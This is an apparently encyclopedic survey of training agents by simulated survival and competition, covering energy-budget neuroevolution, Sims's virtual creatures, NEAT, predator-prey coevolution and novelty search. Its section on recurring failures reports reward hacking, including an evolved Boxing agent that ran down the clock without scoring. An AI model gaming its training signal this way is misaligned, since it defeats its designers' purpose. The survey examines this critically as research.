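# Training autonomous agents by competition for simulated resources and survival-based reinforcement

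## How survival in a simulation can train a controller

Training by simulated survival is a family of methods in which software agents get better at foraging, fighting, walking or driving because doing these things poorly has bad consequences for them in a simulated world. For example, an agent may starve if it forages poorly, fall if it walks poorly, and crash or lose its place to a rival if it drives poorly. The methods come from two research traditions. Evolutionary computation keeps a population of agents and copies the successful ones with small random changes. Reinforcement learning uses a controller's own experience to adjust it so that it collects more reward. Applications range from the virtual creatures of the early 1990s, whose bodies evolved along with their behaviour, to cars in simulated traffic and a language model rewarded for gaining storage space.

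### The training loop

All of these systems run the same loop. An agent observes part of its world and acts, the world changes in response, and the agent observes again. The rule that maps its observations to its actions is its policy. This is usually a neural network, and training changes the network's weights. Nobody can tell from the weights alone whether a policy is good, so the textbook section *Evolutionary Algorithms* treats a policy as a controller and evaluates it by running it in the environment a number of times. Something scarce or dangerous in the environment, such as food, a contested object or the edge of a road, makes the policies' results differ. Some agents gather more or last longer than others, and that difference changes the policies that act in the next round.

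In evolutionary methods, fitness is the score or reproductive success that determines which agents leave copies, and selection is the choice of which agents or behaviours to keep. Neuroevolution uses mutation and selection to improve neural networks without gradients, the calculations that show how a small change in each weight would alter the result.

Reinforcement learning has its own vocabulary. At each step the environment returns a number, the reward. Training tries to raise the return, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counted less:

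G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes each step's reward count γ times as much as the previous step's. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives an example in which γ is 0.99 and the only reward is 1 at the end of the run. An agent that finishes in 15 steps has a return of 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps has a return of 0.84. Discounting also suits survival because it amounts to assuming a chance of 1 − γ that the run ends at each step. With γ = 0.95 and ten steps per second, the agent chooses actions as if it expected to live for about 20 steps, or two seconds.

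In the standard formalism, a run terminates when the agent enters a terminal state, which leads only back to itself and gives zero reward. Dying therefore needs no separate penalty, because an agent that could have kept collecting positive rewards loses all of those future rewards. When rewards are mostly negative, the same rule favors ending the run early, which matters for simulated walkers and drivers.

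### Where survival enters

Survival can enter the loop through a score, through an energy account, or through the reward that an agent collects while its run lasts.

When selection uses a score, the researcher runs every policy in the population, gives each one a number and lets the high scorers leave mutated copies for the next generation. The number may record how long the agent lasted, how far it travelled or how it fared against an opponent. *Evolving soft locomotion in aquatic and terrestrial environments* (2017) selected simulated soft robots using separate objectives for locomotion, low energy use and low use of material. The share of its body that a robot activated stood in for energy use. The robots had no energy store that could run out, so a wasteful robot only compared badly with the others at the end of the trial.

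A simulation can use an agent's energy to determine whether it survives and reproduces, without computing a separate score. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024) released 2,000 agents with random networks onto a grid of 100 by 100 tiles. Each agent starts life with 65 units of energy, loses 0.1 at every step and another 1.0 whenever it does anything other than idle, and gains 20 from each plant it eats. It dies if its energy falls below 0. If it is at least 100 steps old and has at least 85 units, it can use 30 of them to produce one offspring. The offspring inherits its parent's weights with a little random noise added, and those weights stay fixed for life.

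These rules select strongly for foraging. A newborn that acts at every step uses up its 65 units in about 60 steps, well before it is old enough to reproduce, so it must find food or sit still. But the program doesn't measure how well an agent forages. Every agent above the threshold for reproduction may reproduce, no matter how far above it is. This kind of threshold is called a minimal criterion.

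*Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto, 2017) reviews a related approach, in which robots evolve their controllers while they operate, by exchanging parameters when they meet. The review distinguishes the objective function, which a designer states, from selection pressure, which the environment exerts with or without a stated objective. A robot that meets many others spreads its parameters widely, so evolution may make the robots better at meeting one another instead of better at the task. In experiments by Bredeche and Montanier that the review cites, environmental pressure alone drove robots towards self-sustaining behaviour. According to *Population Dynamics in ARIEL Robotics Systems Featuring Embodied Evolution* (2026), energy often serves as a proxy for fitness in such systems, and agents have to balance the energy they use to stay alive against the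 energy they put into reproduction.

Some systems combine an energy account with a score. In *An Investigation of Environmental Influence on the Benefits of Adaptation Mechanisms*, Steyven, Hart and Paechter (2017) simulated 100 robots that each lost 0.5 units of energy per step, up to 0.5 more for moving, and a small amount for communicating. Coloured tokens added or removed energy. A robot that ran out of energy lost its controller and had to build a new one from those that passing robots had broadcast. It chose among them by a weighted lottery, using a score that compared each sender's energy balance with the balances of the robots around it. Improving a score and surviving can conflict. In earlier experiments by Haasdijk and others, cited in the paper, robots got better at their task even where this shortened their lives.

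In reinforcement learning, survival matters because the agent can earn rewards only while its run lasts. The training algorithm uses the agent's actions and the rewards that followed to adjust the weights slightly, making actions with good consequences more likely. When the agent crashes or starves, the run ends and a new one begins with a slightly altered version of the same policy. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this makes better use of experience than evolutionary algorithms do. They point out that evolutionary algorithms discard most of what happened during a life, while reinforcement learning can use the whole sequence of situations and actions. For example, if an agent starves on the way to its first meal, an evolutionary algorithm uses only the fact that it failed.

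### A worked energy budget

A small calculation shows how competition arises in a world where nobody ranks the agents. Suppose that living costs 1 unit a step, that a food item gives 10 units and that the world regrows 5 items a step. The food supply is then worth 50 units a step, and the world can feed

5 × 10 / 1 = 50 agents.

If the agents eat everything that grows, the average agent's position depends only on how many others there are.

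| Agents | Average intake per step | Average balance per step |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.0 | +1.0 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

With 25 agents, an average forager saves a unit every step and eventually has enough to produce an offspring, so the population grows. With 50, the average intake only covers what an agent uses to stay alive, so an agent must take in more than the average to reproduce.

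If half of the 50 agents instead find an item every 8 steps, each of them takes in 1.25 units a step. Together they take 31.25 units, and the other 25 agents share the remaining 18.75, or 0.75 each. A good forager saves 0.25 units a step. If producing an offspring takes 30 units, which pass to the child as its starting energy, a good forager can reproduce after 120 steps. A poor forager loses 0.25 units a step, so one that began with a reserve of 30 starves after the same 120 steps. By then, 25 copies of good foragers have replaced the 25 poor ones.

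The 50 good foragers would need 62.5 units a step to keep eating as they did, but the world still supplies only 50. Each now gets 1 unit, which just replaces what it uses. The skill that let them save enough for an offspring now only keeps them alive, and only a mutant that forages even better will have a surplus to save.

The program that runs this world checks whether each agent has run out of energy and whether it has enough to reproduce. Neither check involves any other agent, but how well an agent does still depends on how it compares with the others, because food that one agent eats is gone for the rest. According to Abrantes and his co-authors, nobody defines a fitness function in an open-ended world of this kind, and fitness emerges from which agents survive and reproduce.

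Fifty is the most agents the food can sustain, assuming that they find every item and use food only to stay alive. If every agent used another unit per step to move, the same food would sustain 25. In practice, populations also do not settle neatly at their limit. *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023) describes a simulated world in which new food grows mainly near existing food, so overeating reduces the future supply. Population and food rose and fell in turn, and three of the five runs ended in collapse.

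To find out how generous to make the world, Steyven and colleagues varied the number of tokens and the value of each, and measured whether robots ended with more or less energy than they started with. They drew an "energy neutral line" through the settings where gains and losses cancelled. Well above the line, robots survive without much skill, so selection does little to improve them. Far below it, they die before evolution can get started. The line passes through quite different worlds, from 300 tokens worth 1,150 units each to 1,150 tokens worth 425 each.

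### The comparison with natural selection

Biologists have summarized Darwin's theory in a few principles that can be used to check how far the comparison with these simulations holds. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave the best-known version: individuals vary, the variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce. He specified no mechanism of inheritance and applied the principles to molecules, cells and whole populations, so they could also apply to software.

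Mutation supplies the variation in a simulated population. In the grid world of Taylor-Davies and colleagues, mutation is the random noise that makes an offspring's weights differ from its parent's. A reinforcement learner varies only in the actions it tries from one moment to the next.

Offspring inherit a copy of their parent's weights, and the copy need not be exact. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, holds that parents and offspring only have to be more alike than individuals picked at random from different generations. What an agent learns during its life is usually not inherited. The robots in the token experiment could learn which colour currently gave energy, but the parameters they passed on did not include that knowledge.

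A program that only deletes its failures does not meet the condition of differential reproduction. Godfrey-Smith considers a population in which disease kills one type faster than another while nobody reproduces, and he largely agrees with those who deny that such culling is natural selection by itself. Differences in the timing of reproduction also count. In another of his cases, every individual splits in two, but type A does so after one day and type B after two. Each individual leaves exactly two offspring, yet A multiplies by 2 every day and B by √2, about 1.41, so A takes over. Such timing differences arise in energy-budget worlds, where an agent that eats faster reaches the reproduction threshold sooner, but not in a ranked population that is replaced all at once each generation.

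Selection does not require limited resources, though they are the most conspicuous part of these simulations. Lewontin called competition for a scarce resource "not integral to the argument." Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. In a simulation, scarcity keeps the population small enough for the computer and keeps raising the standard that an agent must meet, as in the worked example. A programmer can also get part of this effect by capping the population. The grid world of Taylor-Davies and colleagues had a limit of 2,500 agents, and once the population reached it, even a well-fed agent could not reproduce until another agent died.

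As the ceiling shows, a simulation differs from nature in that a designer writes the physics and the death rule. This alone doesn't make the selection less real, and Godfrey-Smith treats the distinction between natural and artificial selection as having no theoretical importance within biology. But a few numbers in a file determine what counts as failure, and those numbers can be odd. In the same grid world, a parent loses 30 units to produce an offspring that starts life with 65, so every birth creates 35 units that no plant supplied, which doesn't happen when animals reproduce.

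Hamon and colleagues observe that most neuroevolution resets the environment to its initial state after each generation and lets agents reproduce according to the reward they have earned, whereas organisms live in surroundings their ancestors have altered and reproduce or die according to the state of their own bodies. When the environment resets, a generation that uses up all its resources leaves its successors no worse off, so restraint brings no benefit.

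Reinforcement learning is the furthest of the three methods from biology, because it changes an agent's policy within its lifetime. An agent that starves in an energy-budget world is removed along with its weights, whereas a reinforcement learner that starves starts again with a policy changed by the failure. It has no offspring, so Lewontin's recipe does not apply, though rewarded actions can loosely be said to "survive". Ranked evolution does follow the recipe, with the program selecting parents by score much as a breeder selects animals. Reproduction on an energy budget is closest to the natural process.

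### Two recurring failures

Reward hacking means scoring well on the training signal in a way that defeats its purpose. Training on survival is prone to this because agents can usually stay alive in more ways than the designer had in mind. *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) recasts standard control tasks as survival tasks. It reports organisms that exploited quirks of their environment to improve their odds of survival, including one in a survival version of the game Boxing that ran down the clock without scoring many points. The paper presents such exploits as creativity, but whether that description is fair depends on what the designer wanted from the game.

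Premature convergence occurs when a population settles on one mediocre solution before finding better ones. Copying causes this because once nearly every agent descends from the same early success, mutation explores only close variations of it. A deceptive fitness score, one that rewards steps leading away from the goal, makes the problem worse. Mating based on chance local encounters, instead of a comparison across the whole population, helps preserve diversity.

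## Simulated robots evolved in contests over a resource

In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures that fought over a cube. Two at a time entered a simulated arena with gravity, friction and collisions, and the creature with more control of the cube after eight seconds got the higher score. Unlike foragers that share a food supply, Sims's creatures were scored in direct contests against opponents that were also evolving, a method called competitive coevolution. As each side improves, the other faces a harder problem, which no designer has to invent. But a score measures only how well a creature did against the opponents it met.

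### Sims's virtual creatures

Sims evolved bodies and controllers together. Each creature was a set of rigid blocks connected by joints. Its genetic description was a graph, a set of nodes joined by links, in which each node described one block and its joint to the rest of the body. A link could lead back to its own node, so a few nodes could produce a chain of identical segments or a matching pair of limbs. Each node also contained a small network of neurons, which the program copied along with the block, so a duplicated leg had its own control circuit. Sensors measured joint angles, contact and the direction of two lights, one in the cube and one in the opponent. The networks' outputs set the muscle forces at the joints.

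The creatures started on opposite sides of the cube. Each had to begin behind a slanted plane that leaned away from the cube, which put taller creatures further back. Without this rule, a creature could have won by growing tall and falling over. At the end of the contest, the program measured the distance from the centre of the cube to the nearest point on each creature. If these distances are d₁ and d₂, the first creature's fitness is

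f₁ = 1 + (d₂ − d₁) / (d₁ + d₂)

and the second creature's is the same with the distances swapped. A creature that finishes 1 unit away while its opponent is 3 units away scores 1.5, and the opponent scores 0.5. If the winner had also shoved its opponent back to 9 units, it would have scored 1.8. Keeping the opponent away therefore pays as well as getting close, and the two scores always average 1. When both creatures were touching the cube, the one that surrounded it more won.

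Sims also had to decide who should fight whom. The simulated contests took up most of the computing time, so the number of them mattered. These are the options for a single population of 300, his typical size:

| Pairing | Contests per generation | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone meets everyone | 44,850 | Too slow |
| Each meets one random opponent | 150 | A weak opponent can make a poor creature look good |
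| Knockout tournament | 299 | Finds a winner, but scores the others unevenly |
| Everyone meets the previous generation's best | 299 | The one to beat can change suddenly |

He had no overall measure of success for comparing them, so he judged the results by eye. He found the last option the most interesting, especially with two separate species that competed only against each other. After each generation the top fifth survived and their offspring filled the remaining places, with higher scorers producing more offspring.

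The creatures found many ways to get to the cube. Some fell forward onto it or reached out an arm, others rolled or crawled like inchworms, and a few grew legs and walked. The better contests began once both species could reach it. Some creatures then pushed the opponent away, some covered the cube, and some knocked it aside and followed it. In some runs the lead switched between the species many times as one countered the other's latest strategy. In one run, a species succeeded early and the other never evolved an effective challenge.

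Sims collected the best creatures from many runs and had them play each other. The winner batted the cube sideways with one arm and caught it with the other. It narrowly beat a single-arm creature that used its light sensors to follow the cube. Most of the others did much the same thing whatever their opponent did. One crab-like creature walked up to the cube, then continued past it and over its opponent. Sims suspected that it was easier for strategies to change over generations than for individuals to evolve the ability to adapt during a contest. He thought that more species might help, because a creature would then have to beat more kinds of opponent.

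Evolving bodies through fights still works in newer simulators. *CompetEvo* (2024) started from three designed bodies, an ant, a bug and a spider, and let their shapes change as the agents trained against one another. The evolved versions won more often than the original designs.

### A duel decided by energy

Stanley and Miikkulainen (2011) replaced the cube with food in *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification*, which first appeared in 2004. Two simulated wheeled robots start on opposite sides of a board, facing away from each other. Moving and turning use up energy, and eating restores it. If the robots collide, the one with more energy wins, so eating can change which robot is the hunter. Each robot starts with enough energy for the whole duel, so neither can starve, and energy matters only in comparison with the opponent's. A robot senses nearby food, the other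 robot, the wall and the difference between the two energy levels.

The robots' controllers evolved through NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which changes a neural network's structure as well as its weights. Every network starts with its inputs connected directly to its outputs, without hidden nodes. Mutations can adjust weights, add a connection, or split an existing connection by inserting a new node. The link into the new node gets a weight of 1 and the link out of it keeps the old weight, so the network behaves almost as it did before. Later mutations can then put the new node to use.

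Growing networks are hard to combine because two parents may have different parts. NEAT solves this by giving each new connection a serial number, called an innovation number, which descendants inherit. Connections with the same number have the same origin, so the program can match the parents' genes when it combines them.

A new node also tends to lower a network's score until evolution has tuned the weights around it, and in open competition the new structure would soon disappear. NEAT protects it by sorting networks into species according to a distance:

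δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W̄

Here E counts the genes beyond the range of the other network's innovation numbers, D counts the unmatched genes within that range, N is the number of genes in the larger network, W̄ is the average difference between matching weights, and the constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ set how much each term counts. Networks closer than a threshold belong to the same species. The method then divides each network's fitness by the number of members in its species. These adjusted values add up to the species' average fitness, which determines how many offspring the species gets. A species therefore gets no extra offspring for being large, and a small one with a promising new structure has time to improve it.

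Stanley and Miikkulainen evolved two populations of 256 networks against each other for 500 generations. Each network played 24 games per generation, two against each of 12 opponents. Four opponents were the champions of the other population's best species. The other eight came at random from a "hall of fame" of champions from all earlier generations. A win earned one point, and a loss or a game with no winner earned nothing.

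In one lineage, the best robot at generation 100 had a network with no hidden nodes and followed its opponent even when the opponent had more energy and would win a collision. By generation 200, the robot rested when it was well behind and let its opponent waste energy, which had required only a change in weights. A hidden node that appeared by generation 267 let it switch suddenly to an all-out attack, so it no longer had to stay close to its opponent all the time and could eat more. By generation 315, another node had improved its timing, and it foraged at a distance until it was sure to win.

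In another run, a robot from generation 313 gave up the race for the second-to-last piece of food and sat still. Its opponent, from generation 210, ate that piece and then headed for the last one, which was far away. The waiting robot was closer, got there first and had more energy when the two met.

Such victories were less one-sided than they look. UT Austin's *NEAT Robot Competitive Coevolution Demo*, a page of films from preliminary experiments, shows a network from generation 313 beating one from generation 210 with the same trick. Over 1,000 games with different food layouts, the generation 313 network won 532 and lost 448. The page also shows a game between the champions of generations 20 and 50 in which neither moved, because both had evolved to save energy by sitting still.

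To compare NEAT with other methods, Stanley and Miikkulainen built a ranking of champions for each run. A champion entered the ranking only if it beat every network already there, each in a match of 288 games. The best network from another run or method then played against this ranking. For example, a network that could beat those up to the 13th of 15 levels scored 13/15, or 86.7%.

| Method | Runs | Average score | Generation at which NEAT was equally good |
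|---|---|---|---|
| NEAT, growing networks | 13 | 91.4% | 343 |
| Fixed structure, 10 hidden nodes | 3 | 40.4% | 24 |
| Fixed structure, 5 hidden nodes | 7 | 80.3% | 159 |
| Fixed structure, copied from the best NEAT network | 5 | 82.4% | 193 |
| Large networks that shrink | 5 | 57.3% | 56 |

The fourth row is the best evidence for growing networks, because its networks had the winning structure from the start and still did worse than networks that had to build their own. Stanley and Miikkulainen attribute this to NEAT tuning a small network first, so that each added part extends something that already works. The 40.4% is less persuasive, because using five hidden nodes instead of ten doubled it. The rankings also contained only networks that NEAT had evolved, so the table measures how well each method does against NEAT's strategies and can't show whether the fixed networks had strengths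 against other opponents.

### When winning is not progress

Runs with shrinking networks produced an average of 23.2 ranking levels, against 15.2 for NEAT, even though their final networks were much weaker. They had beaten their own predecessors more often, but each improvement was smaller. Success against related opponents is a poor measure of general strength, and with some sets of strategies it doesn't indicate general strength at all.

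Suppose that Sims's arena had only three strategies. Cover sits on the cube, Sweep knocks it away before Cover gets there, and Follow tracks the cube wherever it goes but arrives too late if Cover is already on top of it. Using Sims's scale, with invented scores, the strategy in each row earns:

| | Against Cover | Against Sweep | Against Follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Sweep | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
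| Follow | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

In a population of Cover creatures, the first Sweep mutant scores 1.5 while the others score about 1, so its descendants take over. Follow then beats Sweep, and Cover beats Follow, so after three takeovers the population is back where it began. Each new strategy beat the one it replaced, but none of the three is better overall, since each row averages 1.0. Two separate populations evolving against each other can cycle in the same way.

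In *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution*, Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2014) call such cycles a "mediocre stable state", in which the populations keep reusing a few solutions and the constant change looks like competition.

Forgetting makes cycles more likely. Stanley and Miikkulainen give the example of a robot that avoids collisions by dodging left. When its opponents start moving left too, evolution changes the dodge to the right. If the opponents later switch to the right, the robot again can't avoid them, because the weights that produced the left dodge now produce the right one. A network that grows could add a right dodge and keep the left one. The hall of fame counters forgetting more directly, because a robot that has lost an old skill loses games to the old champions it needs that skill to beat.

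Populations can still settle on one strategy when they compete against old opponents. Gomes and colleagues evolved predators and prey against opponents drawn from a hall of fame, but 23 of the 30 runs that used selection by fitness settled on one kind of predator, which drove around at full speed until it saw its prey and then chased it. Predators that waited by a wall or turned on the spot until the prey came close did about as well, but only one of the 30 runs explored those strategies. Novelty search, which rewards unusual behaviour, found a wider range.

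A contest can also become so one-sided that the losing side stops improving. If predators catch every prey in every trial, and prey score only by escaping, then a prey that nearly got away scores zero, just like one that never moved, so selection doesn't favor it. Gomes and colleagues call the dominant side an "unhittable target". Scoring the margin of victory, as Sims did, helps because a creature that loses narrowly still scores more than one that loses badly.

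*Open-endedness induced through a predator-prey scenario using modular robots* (2023) reports a contest that became lopsided for a different reason. A prey robot reproduced if it was close to a predator when the predator died. This rule rewarded prey that stayed close and skilfully avoided capture, but also prey that simply failed to get away, so it put little pressure on the prey to evade. The predators improved but the prey did not improve comparably, so the study does not claim to have achieved coevolution.

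Experimenters can help by giving each side its own advantage. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, a 2010 review, describes experiments in which prey robots could move twice as fast as predators but sensed them only within half a centimetre, while predators could see prey from a metre away.

### Predators and prey over 150,000 generations

Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, tried to produce lasting improvement from such a contest. They distinguish between local progress, which is doing better against current opponents, historical progress, which is doing better against past ones, and global progress, which is doing better against all possible ones. In their view, earlier experiments, including Stanley and Miikkulainen's, had not shown global progress and had lasted only a few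 hundred generations.

Simione and Nolfi simulated a predator robot chasing a prey robot around an arena three metres square for up to 100 seconds. The predator scored more the sooner it touched the prey, and the two scores added up to 1. A capture after 40 seconds, for example, gave the predator 0.6 and the prey 0.4. They gave the prey a somewhat higher top speed, tuned so that neither side would reach the maximum or minimum score. The neural networks had a fixed structure, so the robots could improve only through changes to the weights.

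They compared three training variants, each with populations of 80 predators and 80 prey:

- **Standard.** Ten robots evolve for 100 generations against ten opponents. To get a varied set, the program groups the 80 opponents by which robots do well against them and takes the best from each group. It then tests the ten evolved robots and the 80 originals against all 80 opponents and keeps the best 80, giving more weight to success against strong opponents.
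- **Simplified.** The procedure is the same, but the ten opponents are simply those with the highest average scores, and success against every opponent counts equally.
- **Vanilla.** All robots evolve against all 80 opponents, without a separate test.

The test at the end of each round is meant to detect what Simione and Nolfi call opportunistic changes, which improve a robot's performance against the ten training opponents but worsen it against others. A robot that has only found a trick against those ten will probably do badly against the other 70, which took no part in that round's training. Predators and prey took turns to evolve, switching every 500 generations.

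Simione and Nolfi ran each variant five times for 150,000 generations, then tested robots from every 10,000th generation against opponents from earlier and later generations. In the Standard variant, predators from the last generation scored about 0.25 against prey of their own generation, which corresponds to catching the prey after roughly 75 seconds. Against prey from generation 10,000 they scored about 0.6, or roughly 40 seconds. If tested only against prey of their own generation, the predators would have looked poor, because the prey had improved too.

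The next table gives the last generation at which the tests found significant progress. Simione and Nolfi tested global progress against opponents from the final generation, which the earlier robots had never met.

| Variant | Historical, predators | Historical, prey | Global, predators | Global, prey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 130,000 | 140,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Simplified | 140,000 | 140,000 | 90,000 | 110,000 |
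| Vanilla | None | None | None | None |

The Vanilla robots kept adapting to their current opponents without getting better at the task, although they faced more opponents at a time than the others. The separate test therefore seems to have mattered more than the number of opponents. Simione and Nolfi claim global progress over more than 100,000 generations, which matches the results for the prey, but the predators' measured progress ended earlier. Opponents from later generations of the same experiment are also only a sample of all possible opponents, and probably resemble the ones a robot has already met.

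Progress did not last noticeably longer with the varied opponents of the Standard variant, as the first two rows show, but the final robots were better. Standard predators scored significantly higher against Simplified prey than against Standard prey, and Standard prey likewise did better against Simplified predators. Standard robots also behaved in more complex ways, as measured by how much they changed speed and direction from one step to the next. Some prey could escape both forwards and backwards and switched direction to suit the situation. The two variants differ in both the variety of opponents and the extra weight for beating strong ones, and the experiment does not separate these effects.

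Simione and Nolfi's fixed networks kept improving for far longer than the 500 generations of the robot duel. This also qualifies Stanley and Miikkulainen's case for growing networks, though they may be right that a fixed structure must eventually reach a limit.

### Later tests of the same ideas

In *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025) returned to the predator-prey task with a different controller and a newer evolutionary algorithm. They compared a version of the 2019 method, now called Generalist, with three methods that train robots against an archive of past opponents. One used a simple archive of champions, one removed weaker members from its archive, and one filled a shared archive from ten separate populations. Each method had ten runs and the same total simulated experience.

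All four methods produced global progress in the long run. This revises the 2019 paper's more pessimistic view that archives guarantee progress against old opponents but not new ones. The robots still got worse at times under the archive methods, and only Generalist improved in every phase. When Nolfi and Pagliuca matched the best predators against the best prey from all four methods, Generalist predators averaged 0.57, compared with 0.28 for the simple archive and 0.42 for the shared one. The comparison did not include a plain variant like Vanilla, so it does not retest the finding that ordinary coevolution makes no lasting progress. It also comes from the same laboratory and uses the same task.

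One champion Generalist predator did well against most prey, but it spun harmlessly on the spot when a particular prey moved back and forth in front of it.

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) tested the value of past opponents in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Small programs called warriors share a simulated computer's memory, and each tries to make the others crash while it keeps running. A warrior may copy itself to many places, search for its enemies, or scatter instructions that kill any process that runs them. The researchers used a large language model to write warriors and propose changes to them, and kept the successful versions.

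The researchers first evolved warriors against one opponent at a time. Together, these specialists could defeat or draw with 283 of 294 warriors written by people, but a single specialist defeated only about 28% of them. The researchers then evolved warriors in rounds, with each new warrior facing the champions of all earlier rounds. Over many rounds, the warriors became more general. The human-written warriors had taken no part in the training, so testing against them gives more independent evidence than testing against related warriors.

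The warriors from separate runs also behaved more alike as the rounds went on, even though the search within each round preserved variety by keeping the best warrior for each combination of memory use and number of processes.

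## Premature convergence in evolved maze robots

A population can settle on a poor solution even when its members have no opponents and the task never changes. The best-known demonstration uses a simulated robot in a maze. Joel Lehman and NEAT's co-inventor Kenneth Stanley first described it in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008) and extended it in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). They scored each robot by how close to the exit it finished, and in the harder of their two mazes, selecting for this score kept nearly every evolutionary run from finding the way out.

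### A score that leads into a dead end

The robot has six rangefinders, which measure the distance to the nearest obstacle, and four radar sensors that work like a compass pointing to the exit. The outputs of its neural network turn it and drive it forwards or backwards. After 400 time steps, the program measures the robot's straight-line distance d from the exit and computes its fitness:

f = 300 − d

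The constant only keeps the fitness positive. NEAT picks high scorers as parents, and new robots replace old ones one at a time in a population of 250. A run succeeds when a robot finishes within 5 units of the exit, and fails if none has done so after 250,000 trials, equivalent to 1,000 generations.

Both mazes have dead ends that lead close to the exit. In the medium maze, a robot can beat the dead end's score by going partway along a winding path, but in the hard maze it must first pass through areas where its score is much lower. Lehman and Stanley ran each maze 40 times with this score as the fitness, 40 times with parents picked at random, and 40 times with novelty search, a method that rewards robots for ending up somewhere new.

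| Parents chosen by | Medium maze, runs solved | Hard maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Random choice | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |

In the hard maze, selecting parents by fitness worked no better than selecting them at random. The 2011 paper reports three successes for fitness in one passage and four in another, but the difference doesn't affect this comparison. In the medium maze, selecting by fitness always produced a robot that found the exit, but it took 56,334 trials on average, about three times as many as novelty search.

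Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm that follows the fitness score is unlikely to reach the goal in a reasonable time. By this definition, the score is what makes a maze deceptive, and the same maze could be easy with a different score. Measuring distance along the corridors instead of through the walls would remove the dead end's advantage, but the designer would already have to know the route to the goal.

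In *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence*, Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis (2017) repeated the experiment with 100 runs per method. In the hard maze, the average best fitness under the distance score rose to about 260 almost at once and then stopped rising. The best robots were typically about 40 units from the exit, on the wrong side of a wall.

### How a small lead takes over

Suppose that a maze has the following places, with invented distances:

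| Where the robot stops | Distance to exit | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 150 | 150 |
| Dead end | 40 | 260 |
| Detour, first leg | 190 | 110 |
| Detour, second leg | 120 | 180 |
| Detour, third leg | 60 | 240 |
| Exit | 0 | 300 |

Early in the run, one robot drives straight towards the exit and stops in the dead end. Suppose that its higher score gives it and its descendants 10% more offspring per generation than the rest of the population. If p is their share of the population, the ratio p/(1 − p) then grows by a factor of 1.1 every generation. Starting from one robot in 250, the lineage spreads like this:

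| Generation | Share of the population |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% |
| 25 | 4% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 75 | 84% |
| 100 | 98% |

The lineage grows past half of the population after 58 generations and past 99% after 106, in a run of 1,000. If its members had twice as many offspring as the others, it would reach half in 8 generations. The calculation leaves out chance, which often eliminates a new lineage while it has only a few members.

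By generation 100, almost every new robot is a slightly altered copy of one that drives into the dead end, and most of these copies stop near the same spot. Occasionally a mutant turns away and reaches the first leg of the detour. It scores 110 in a population that scores about 260, so it probably leaves no offspring. Robots that reach the second or third leg also score less than those in the dead end, so selection eliminates every robot that completes only part of the right route.

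Suppose one offspring in 1,000 has a mutation that takes it one stage further along the route, and the route needs four of these mutations. A population that kept each partial success would need roughly 4,000 offspring, whereas the chance of all four mutations occurring at once is one in a trillion per offspring. Lehman and Stanley call the partial successes stepping stones, and their main complaint about fitness scores is that the scores often fail to reward these stepping stones.

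### Rewarding new behaviour

Novelty search ignores the distance to the exit, except to check whether a robot has got there. The experimenter chooses a description of behaviour, which in the maze is the robot's final position. A robot's novelty is its average distance from the k nearest positions where other robots have stopped:

ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k

Here x is the robot's final position and μ₁ to μₖ are its nearest neighbours. Lehman and Stanley set k to 15. The neighbours can come from the current population or from an archive of positions that were unusual when a robot first stopped there. The search works as follows:

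1. Create a population of robots with small, random networks.
2. Let each robot drive for 400 steps and record where it stops.
3. End the search if a robot has reached the exit.
4. Otherwise, compute each robot's novelty.
5. Add a robot's position to the archive if its novelty is above a threshold.
6. Choose parents with high novelty, mutate copies of their networks, replace existing robots with the offspring, and return to step 2.

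In Lehman and Stanley's first version, the threshold for entering the archive fell by 5% if 2,500 trials passed without a new entry, and rose by 20% if more than four robots entered in that time.

Suppose k = 3. A robot in a crowded dead end might have neighbours 1, 2 and 3 units away, which gives it a novelty of 2. A robot on the first leg of the detour, with neighbours 30, 40 and 50 units away, has a novelty of 40 and becomes a parent despite its low fitness. As its descendants fill that corridor, novelty there falls, and the robots that go further have the highest novelty.

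Novelty search is practical in a maze because the walls limit where a robot can stop, and many different networks stop in the same place. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, robots could find endless new positions by wandering outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and fitness-based search solved it in 2.

The performance of novelty search also depends on how behaviour is described. When the program treated all positions within each square of a 4-by-4 grid as identical, novelty search still solved the hard maze but needed 117,107 trials on average, about three times as many as before. It did much worse when the description was only the robot's fitness, solving the maze in 11 of 40 runs. Under that description, a robot in the dead end and one in a distant corridor count as the same if they are equally far from the exit.

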